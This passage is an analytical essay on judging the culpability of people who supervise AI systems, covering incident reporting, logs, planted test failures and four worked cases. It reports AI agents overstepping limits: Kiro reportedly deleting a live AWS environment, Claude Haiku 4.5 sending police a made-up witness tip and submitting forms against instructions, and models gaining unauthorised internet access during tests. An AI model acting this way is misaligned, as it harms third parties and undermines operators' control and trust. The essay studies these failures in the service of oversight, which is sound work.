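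This does not contradict McKay and colleagues, whose review covered programmes more broadly. Kyriakeli and colleagues could not search three major databases, so they may have missed some studies. They found that staff were generally less distressed where employers were supportive and not punitive. That is a good reason to support a radiologist who has missed a cancer, whether or not doing so leads to more reports. But most of the studies questioned people only once, so less distressed staff may just have viewed their employers more kindly.

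An employer could test how promised protection affects reporting by people who supervise AI, and could do so better than hospitals have so far with their staff. It could promise protection to a randomly chosen half of its teams and plant the same number of harmless AI failures in every team's work. It could then calculate the share of planted failures that supervisors caught and reported. Researchers rarely know the true number of incidents in a hospital, so they cannot calculate the share that staff report.

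### What logs leave out

Many AI systems record every output and approval, so an employer may learn about a failure even if no one reports it. Flight recorders have long done something similar in aviation, and Houtman found that pilots and controllers report the incidents that recorders would reveal anyway.

An engineer who fears punishment has reason to report only the mistakes that are likely to be discovered anyway. Suppose the engineer expects discipline for hiding a mistake to be ten times as unpleasant as the paperwork and embarrassment of reporting it. If reporting protects the engineer from discipline, it is the better choice whenever the chance of discovery is above 10%. The chance is well above that for a deleted database, but below it for a doubt the engineer never mentioned. Logs may therefore increase reports of failures the employer already knows about without helping to reveal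 the rest.

A log may show that a nurse rejected a chatbot's dose at 3:10 a.m., but not that the nurse was about to accept it when a pharmacist happened to call about the same patient. To the employer, it looks as if the safeguard worked, and only the nurse can explain that the patient was lucky. Skipped checks are also hard to see. A log can show that a radiologist had a scan open for four minutes, but not that they spent three of those minutes answering a colleague's question.

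People still need to review the failures that a machine detects. The FAA's system for airport approaches flagged possible cases of aircraft flying too close together, but staff investigated only those in which the aircraft kept less than 70% of the required distance. In 2012, the agency also moved investigations from more than 300 local facilities to three regional offices with 16 investigators in total. Managers at 15 of the 25 facilities that auditors visited worried that the regional offices lacked the staff or local knowledge to investigate properly. A company whose AI agents produce millions of log entries will have the same problem on a larger scale.

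Logs can also make confidential reporting harder. At Naviair, the supervisor on duty puts reports in a locked compartment that only the safety investigators can open. But if a hospital's managers can search the chatbot's log, they can easily work out who wrote an anonymous report about a wrong dose on one ward on Tuesday night. The hospital would have to restrict access to both the log and the report.

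Some legal protections also depend on how an incident came to light. An earlier EU aviation rule, *Protection of the source of information* (2008), required governments not to prosecute unintentional breaches of the law that came to their attention "only because they have been reported". It made an exception for gross negligence, and the 2014 regulation uses similar wording. If an engineer's approval is in a log that investigators would have read anyway, a prosecutor can argue that the report was not the only reason the breach came to light. This kind of protection therefore becomes weaker for the person supervising an AI system as the system records more.

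### How AI could affect candour

Barry Kirwan, a safety culture specialist at EUROCONTROL, considered how AI assistants might change reporting in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture*. Three experts judged how an AI assistant that could act on its own initiative might affect the answer to each of the 48 questions in a survey that European aviation organisations use to measure their safety culture. They expected a high impact on "just culture and reporting". Kirwan calls the results speculative because such assistants did not yet exist in aviation. He planned to survey about 50 pilots and controllers after they had worked with prototypes in simulations.

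The paper is most useful in explaining why people might become less open. Suppose a pilot reports having considered that the AI might be right but preferred to rely on experience. Investigators need this information to understand the decision, but it could cause trouble for the pilot in court. Pilots might leave such thoughts out of their reports, or avoid the problem by always agreeing with the AI when they are unsure. Either response would hide doubts that could have warned others about the system.

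Kirwan also suggests that an AI assistant could record the events leading up to an incident and let the person add their own account, which would save time and reduce reliance on memory. The assistant could also show where staff regularly depart from a procedure, which may mean the procedure needs changing. But managers would have to make sure that the assistants did not act as "snitches". If a nurse learns that an assistant's records have led to a colleague's warning letter, the nurse may only repeat the log in future reports.

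Nobody has shown how strong this effect would be. Some supervisors might be more willing to talk if a log could prove they had only two seconds to react. Employers should also make it easy to report a doubt. Christensen lists ease of use, training and a sense that reporting is worthwhile, along with fear of the consequences, as factors that affect whether people report. An engineer who answers dozens of approval prompts a day is unlikely to fill in a two-page form about one that seemed odd, but might press a button marked "not sure about this" and explain later.

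### Protecting only people who report themselves

New Zealand's aviation regulator, the CAA, protects people under just culture principles if they report their own involvement in a complete, accurate and timely way. It withholds this protection if they do not report their involvement, or if there is evidence of recklessness or repeated at-risk behaviour. *Regulatory enforcement policy* (Cooze, 2022) likewise makes enforcement more likely when a report is "patently incomplete, or inaccurate".

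The Civil Aviation Act 2023 supports this approach. Under it, the regulator's director may take enforcement action against someone who reported an incident only if the public interest in doing so outweighs the harm to future reporting. The regulator also says it has never taken punitive action against anyone who reported themselves promptly and fully. This gives people a strong reason to report mistakes they know about.

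The New Zealand rule works less well for people who supervise AI, because many do not know they have made a mistake. A radiologist who misses a tumour because the AI missed it too has nothing to report until someone finds the cancer, perhaps years later. A radiologist who knowingly skips a check can report it the same afternoon. Employers who copied the rule unchanged could therefore protect the radiologist who skipped the check but not the one who tried to find the tumour and failed.

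Denmark's system suggests a solution. When a pilot reports an air traffic controller's error, the controller keeps their immunity by also reporting the event. An employer could treat a log entry, or a cancer found later, like the pilot's report. The employer would show the supervisor what had been found and protect them if they gave an honest account within, say, 72 hours of learning of the failure.

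Employers should also be careful about excluding people who report repeatedly from protection against discipline. Alaska Airlines had a reporting policy, reproduced by GAIN Working Group E, that allowed discipline for a series of errors showing a general lack of care. It defined a series as "anything over one", although managers could consider the risk and the circumstances. A supervisor who catches 95% of 200 AI failures a year would miss a second failure after about ten weeks on average. If they learned of every miss and reported it, their honest reports would soon make them look careless.

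The New Zealand regulator also gives significant weight to death or serious injury when deciding how to respond, because the public interest may require someone to be held accountable. It adds that this should not discourage people from reporting incidents that did no harm. Near misses are therefore the safest incidents for a supervisor to report, and an employer that wants more reports should start by asking for near misses.

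### Incident schemes for AI

Most existing schemes for reporting AI incidents are not designed to collect supervisors' doubts. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, and defines these by the resulting harm, such as a death or serious damage to property. Since 2021, the US road safety regulator has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated cars and driver assistance systems. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that accepts submissions from anyone, relies heavily on news stories.

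These schemes can reveal that a particular system keeps failing, but they rarely capture near misses, such as a nurse almost accepting a wrong dose. The nurse must first report it to the hospital, which may prefer not to tell the developer, and the developer may decide that nothing serious happened. Companies and managers also have reasons to keep incident counts low. At an air traffic control facility serving Dallas and Fort Worth, investigators found in 2005 and again in 2008 that managers had deliberately recorded controllers' errors as pilots' errors or as non-events.

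A reporting scheme for supervisors would need to let them report directly to someone outside their employer, as US pilots can report to NASA. It would also need staff who understand the AI system and reply to those who report. Naviair requires most of its investigators to keep working as air traffic controllers, which gives them credibility with the colleagues they interview. An investigator who regularly supervises the same chatbot would be more likely to recognise why a wrong dose looked right to a supervisor during a night shift.

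## An adapted test applied to four cases

An investigator who learns of an AI failure from a report or a log still has to judge the supervisor. The tests by Reason, Marx and NHS England already contain most of the questions for doing this. The investigator needs to ask them in a different order, and to answer some of them with measurements instead of a manager's guess about what peers would have done.

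### Six steps

| Step | Question | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Could anyone have done the job with the information, time, skill and authority this supervisor had? | Crootof and colleagues' conditions; asking this first is an inference from cases like the *John S. McCain* |
| 2 | What checking did the employer require, and did it allow time for it? | Reason's question about workable procedures; Hand's formula where the employer specified nothing |
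| 3 | What did the supervisor know, or have reason to know, about this type of failure? | The airlines' foresight test; limiting it to the *type* of failure is an inference |
| 4 | How do trained peers perform on the same case, as judged by people who don't know the outcome? | Johnston's substitution test; hiding the outcome is an idea from Lea and colleagues; measuring peers with planted failures is an inference |
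| 5 | Did the supervisor choose to pay less attention, and did they understand the risk? | Marx's categories and the philosophical idea of tracing |
| 6 | What should happen to the supervisor, and what should the organisation change? | Marx's responses and the NHS system review; requiring both answers every time is an inference |

Nobody has tried these steps together, so they are a proposal and not a validated tool.

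Before step 1, the assessor needs to know what kind of oversight the employer expected from the supervisor. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding kinds of effective oversight. In a handover, the person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person spots bad output and decides whether to override it. In synergy, the person overrides bad output and trusts good output, so that the two together may do better than either alone. An employer that trained someone only for handovers can't fairly blame that person for missing a subtle error.

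If the answer to step 1 is no, the missed intervention is not culpable. If the supervisor did the checks in step 2 and had no warning under step 3, their reliance on the system was reasonable. The assessor should apply step 5 in every case, because a supervisor who watched a film made a bad choice even if nobody could have caught the failure, and the assessor can judge that choice by the risk it created.

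### Planting failures to measure peers

Suppose a radiologist accepted an AI tool's all-clear on a scan that showed a cancer. To answer step 4, the hospital puts a copy of the scan, with the same prompts from the same version of the tool, into the worklists of 20 colleagues at about the same point in their shifts. They know that the hospital sometimes plants scans, but not when. The software withdraws the copy once a colleague signs the report, so it never reaches a patient's record. Someone who hasn't heard what happened to the patient counts how many colleagues caught the cancer.

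If 12 of the 20 miss it, the true share of such radiologists who would miss it probably lies between 36% and 81%. If two miss it, the range is about 1% to 32%. Twenty people are therefore enough to distinguish a failure that many would miss from one that few would, but not a 40% miss rate from a 60% one.

Planting failures throughout the year gives better figures. Suppose each of the 20 radiologists reads 17,600 scans a year and the tool fails on one in 1,000, so each encounters about 18 real failures. If the hospital plants another 18 per radiologist, it will have 360 known failures and can estimate the department's catch rate to within about five percentage points. It will also have that estimate before an accident, when nobody has a stake in the result.

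The planted scans double the failure rate, and people catch more failures when failures are more common. The department's measured catch rate will therefore be somewhat too high, which makes the comparison slightly unfair to the accused radiologist. The hospital can reduce this bias by planting few scans, and can allow for the rest by treating the measured rate as an upper limit.

The method suits work on a screen. Anthropic did something similar when it planted dangerous commands among Claude Code's approval prompts, and a company could do the same with its own engineers in an isolated copy of its systems. Drivers are harder to test because they expect something to happen when they are in a simulator or on a closed track with a dummy. If nobody had imagined a failure before it occurred, the employer can only replay it afterwards.

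### Correcting a person's history for exposure

Reason's tree ends with a question about the person's history of unsafe acts. When Reason published it, that history could include little more than the acts that colleagues had noticed, the person had reported or an accident had exposed. If an AI system logs every output and approval, an employer can go back and find errors that the supervisor missed but that harmed nobody. A supervisor's record will therefore look worse the longer they have worked and the harder the employer searches.

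Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found four cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to the open internet during security tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. That is about one case in 120 million transcripts, and one case from January was not discovered until August. An employer that searches an accused engineer's log this thoroughly will probably find something, but the finding is weak evidence about the engineer unless the employer searches colleagues' logs in the same way.

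The employer should also compare the person's misses with the number expected of a typical peer. For each kind of failure, it multiplies the number the person faced by the rate at which peers miss that kind, then adds up the results. Suppose peers miss 50% of subtle failures and 4% of plain ones, and two radiologists each have 11 misses on record.

| Radiologist | Subtle failures faced | Plain failures faced | Expected misses | Actual misses |
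|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100 | 9 | 11 |
| B | 0 | 110 | 4.4 | 11 |

A typical radiologist with A's caseload would have 11 or more misses roughly one time in four. With B's caseload, that would happen about one time in 200, so B's record deserves a closer look. It doesn't prove carelessness, because in a department of 20 people, luck alone would produce a record that bad about once in ten years.

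The calculation needs to include every failure the person faced. Nobody can ever count them all in real work, because some errors get past both the tool and the radiologist. This is a good reason to base the history on planted failures, whose number is known.

### The Tempe driver

Most of the case against Rafaela Vasquez rests on step 5. An attentive operator would have had the time and the controls to respond, Uber banned phones, and the danger of looking down was obvious. Nobody measured how Uber's other operators would have performed, so step 4 can't be answered.

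She chose to use the phone, but it is less certain that she understood the risk. She told investigators that the phone was in her purse, which suggests that she knew she had broken a rule. But people also hide conduct that seemed harmless at the time, and many uneventful trips may have made her complacent about the risk. Her conduct was therefore at least at-risk behaviour and possibly reckless. Uber would have had good reason to take her off the job even if there had been no crash.

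For Uber, step 6 would mean putting the second operator back, checking a sample of the camera recordings, and finding out who approved the changes that left one person alone with the system.

### A radiologist who accepts a wrong all-clear

Suppose the radiologist had the scan open for four minutes, the time the hospital allows, and nobody had warned them that the tool misses this kind of tumour. The cancer is found a year later. The radiologist had the skill to see it and the authority to overrule the tool, so step 1 doesn't settle the case.

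If 12 of the 20 colleagues also miss the planted copy, the radiologist is not at fault and should get support. The hospital has to change the task, perhaps by having radiologists record their own reading before the tool shows its result, and then plant the scan again to see whether the change worked. If it didn't, the hospital should stop telling patients that a radiologist checks the tool for tumours of this kind.

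If only two colleagues miss it, the radiologist did worse than most peers would have, but a competent radiologist will sometimes be one of the two. The assessor should therefore look for a choice that explains the miss, such as reading scans while on the phone, and compare the radiologist's record with the expected number of misses. If neither check finds a problem, the miss is human error. If the record is far worse than expected, the hospital should retrain the radiologist or change which scans they read.

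The verdict would be harsher if the radiologist had read a bulletin warning radiologists to look again at this kind of scan. Skipping the second look would then be at-risk behaviour, or reckless if the radiologist understood the danger and had no good reason to skip it.

### Kiro and the deleted environment

In December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), used the company's coding agent Kiro to make changes to a live system. The agent reportedly concluded that it needed to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour outage followed, mainly affecting China, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

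This account comes from the *Financial Times*, which relied on four unnamed people. Amazon never published its internal report on the outage, as TechRadar reports in *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

In a public rebuttal, Amazon attributed the outage to user error. It said the cause was "misconfigured access controls", not AI, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual work. It described the interruption as brief and limited to Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they are spending, in one of 39 regions, and said no customer had asked about it. Amazon neither confirmed nor denied in the rebuttal that Kiro deleted the environment.

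Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* adds that Kiro normally needed two people to sign off on its changes, but that this time it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected because of a human error. If so, the engineer may not have known that the agent could delete anything important, and would then have lacked the information step 1 requires.

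Step 2 is just as unclear. After the outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which suggests it had not always required this before. Perhaps the two-person rule covered changes to code but not actions the agent took directly with an engineer's permissions. Confirming this would require the internal report.

A senior AWS employee said that engineers had let an AI agent resolve an issue "without intervention" and that the resulting outages were "entirely foreseeable", according to The Decoder. That is a fair criticism of whoever decides what agents can access, because knowing that agents make mistakes is enough reason to limit their access. To blame the engineer under step 3, Amazon would have to show that the engineer had reason to expect this type of failure. The employee counted at least two outages, and staff linked another outage to the assistant Amazon Q Developer.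 The case against the engineer would be stronger if that outage came first and the engineer had heard about it, but Amazon says the claim of a second event is entirely false.

Nobody has published anything that would answer steps 4 or 5. The engineer might have inherited the wide permissions, set them by mistake, or widened them on purpose to avoid waiting for two colleagues. The engineer's conduct could therefore be anything from blameless to reckless, so outsiders shouldn't reach a verdict.

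Amazon could still check its claim that the cause was user error and "not AI" by applying the substitution test to the agent, Kiro. The permissions explain why the deletion was possible, but not why it happened. Amazon could give several competent engineers the same task and permissions in a copy of the system. If most of them would have deleted the environment, Amazon is right that the tool made no difference. If hardly any would, the agent's choice was also a cause, which wouldn't make Kiro blameworthy but would change what Amazon needs to fix.

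The finding about the organisation does not depend on the engineer. By Amazon's own account, one misconfigured role was enough to take down a service, so mandatory review is a sensible response.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

At about 11:30 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a real unsolved homicide. Anthropic had given it the task of "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One of the pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police department collects tips.

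The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the site did not describe the perpetrator. Anthropic had forbidden the model to buy anything, log in to a site, open an account, give out personal details or make a destructive submission. But Anthropic acknowledged that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", in a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

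The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody at the department read it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The department called the delay unacceptable.

It is hard to say whom to assess, because no published account mentions anyone watching this run. Gaube and colleagues point out that oversight requires an employer to assign particular people to it. If nobody had that job, there was no supervisor who failed at it. The test can still cover the people who wrote the instructions, gave the model access to live websites, reviewed the transcripts and decided when to call the police. Anthropic has not identified any of them.

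Whoever wrote the instructions had clearly thought about what the model might do on real websites, since they banned five kinds of action. Leaving out forms looks like a gap in the list rather than indifference to the risk. The omission may not have mattered much. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that in a related test, Anthropic told Claude to fill in forms but stop before the final step, and several times Claude submitted the form anyway because it expected another confirmation page. Blocking submissions in software would have been safer than adding another instruction.

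For step 4, Anthropic could give the same brief to other people who design such tests and count how many would block forms. The publicity has made it nearly impossible to find people who don't know the outcome, so Anthropic would need to disguise the brief, perhaps by replacing the police site with a charity's donation page.

Anthropic's staff probably learned more about this type of failure over the summer. Novaknown cites press reports that Claude agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications through a US State Department form, one in May and 19 in August. If staff knew about the May application before 18 July, they had a specific reason to block forms, but the date it was discovered is not public. By August they had much less excuse for leaving live websites open to the models, because Anthropic had disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests.

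Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip because its reviewers started with cybersecurity tests and reached lower-risk ones last. That order made sense, since a break-in can do far more damage than a web form. The nine days it then took to tell the police are harder to defend, because somebody already knew about the tip and no one had to stay alert for a rare event. Anthropic said it told the police as soon as its technical review was complete, but it had shut down the testing process on the day it found the tip. It could have sent a short warning that day and the details later. For comparison, pilots in Europe have 72 hours to report an occurrence. Whether any individual deserves blame depends on who made the decision to wait and what they were still trying to find out.

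Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. Novaknown objects that the impact was minimal because of the police department's spam filter. The filter should not affect the verdict, because the staff would have made the same decisions even if a detective had spent a week looking for the invented witness.

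Anthropic added a validation step for future tests and turned off internet access for all its internal testing until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Step 6 is meant to produce changes like these.

### Where the original tests differ

| Case | Reason's tree | Marx's model | Adapted test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe driver | Possible reckless violation | At-risk or reckless | At-risk or reckless; Uber must also change the job |
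| Radiologist, 12 of 20 peers miss it | Blameless error | Human error | Human error; the hospital must change the task |
| Radiologist, 2 of 20 peers miss it | Possible negligent error | Human error | Human error unless a choice or a poor record explains it |
| Kiro engineer | Too few facts | Too few facts | Too few facts about the engineer; Amazon's access controls were too weak |
| Philadelphia | No known supervisor | No known supervisor | No known supervisor; Anthropic should have blocked forms and told the police sooner |

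Vasquez could fare much better under the NHS's *Being fair tool* than under the adapted test. If most of Uber's operators used their phones, her peers would have acted as she did, and managers would go back to examining the system without judging her choice. Under the adapted test, she is responsible for that choice whatever her colleagues did. The two tests should rarely differ in this way, because they do so only in a workplace where most people have stopped trying.

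Under Reason's tree, a radiologist who misses a cancer is more culpable if peers mostly catch it, even if the radiologist was trying as hard as they were. Marx's model avoids that, but it gives the hospital no reason to check whether the radiologist misses more cancers than others do.

In the Kiro and Philadelphia cases, the adapted test produces findings about the companies even though the individuals remain unknown. An investigator using Reason's tree could reach the same findings by treating each management decision as a separate act, but would have to come up with that step independently.

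### Objections

The adapted test takes longer than the old ones. Twenty radiologists who each spend four minutes on a planted scan use only 80 minutes in all, but slipping the copies into their worklists unnoticed could take weeks. Rebuilding an AWS environment for several engineers would take far more work. After a miss, an employer can support the supervisor and fix obvious faults straight away, and keep the full six-step test for cases where it is considering discipline. A supervisor shouldn't lose pay while waiting for the result.

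Critics could also say that the test excuses nearly everyone. Someone who skims every scan but never touches a phone leaves little evidence of a choice, and many of their misses will look like ordinary error. Planted failures can help identify these reviewers. Suppose again that one reviewer in ten skims and misses 20% of failures, while the others miss 5%. If a reviewer misses 10 of 50 planted failures, the chance that they skim rises from 10% to about 99%. In practice, a few such reviewers will have some other problem, such as poor eyesight, so the manager should talk to the reviewer before deciding anything.

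Someone who skims only on Friday afternoons will probably not be caught. An employer could catch more of these people by planting more failures and tracking where everyone looks, but staff who feel watched all day may become less willing to report their doubts. Failing to catch a few careless people is probably less harmful than that.

The most serious problem is that employers would apply the test to themselves. Cromie describes culpability in an organisation as a social process. Someone frames an incident as possibly culpable, gathers information, and records it for decision-makers, who interpret it and decide on discipline. A written test mainly guides the interpretation, so a company that controls the earlier stages can influence the answer before anyone reaches step 1.

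Amazon called the Kiro outage a user error before outsiders could see any of the evidence. Corey Quinn, who writes about AWS, argued that a company with a healthy engineering culture would have accepted that its tool contributed and said what it was changing, while one with an unhealthy culture explains that "the human is at fault". jmason.ie's *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (2026) quotes the passage. The criticism is a little unfair, because Amazon did announce changes. In a statement about different outages, Amazon also described both the person's part and its own, saying that its systems had let a user error have a broader impact than it should have.

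In Philadelphia, the police found the tip in their own records, but the public information about the test's instructions comes from Anthropic. An employer that judges its own supervisors should at least give the accused person the log, the peer results and the written answer to each step, and let an outside assessor see everything it withholds from the public. At Amazon, that would include the internal report on Kiro.
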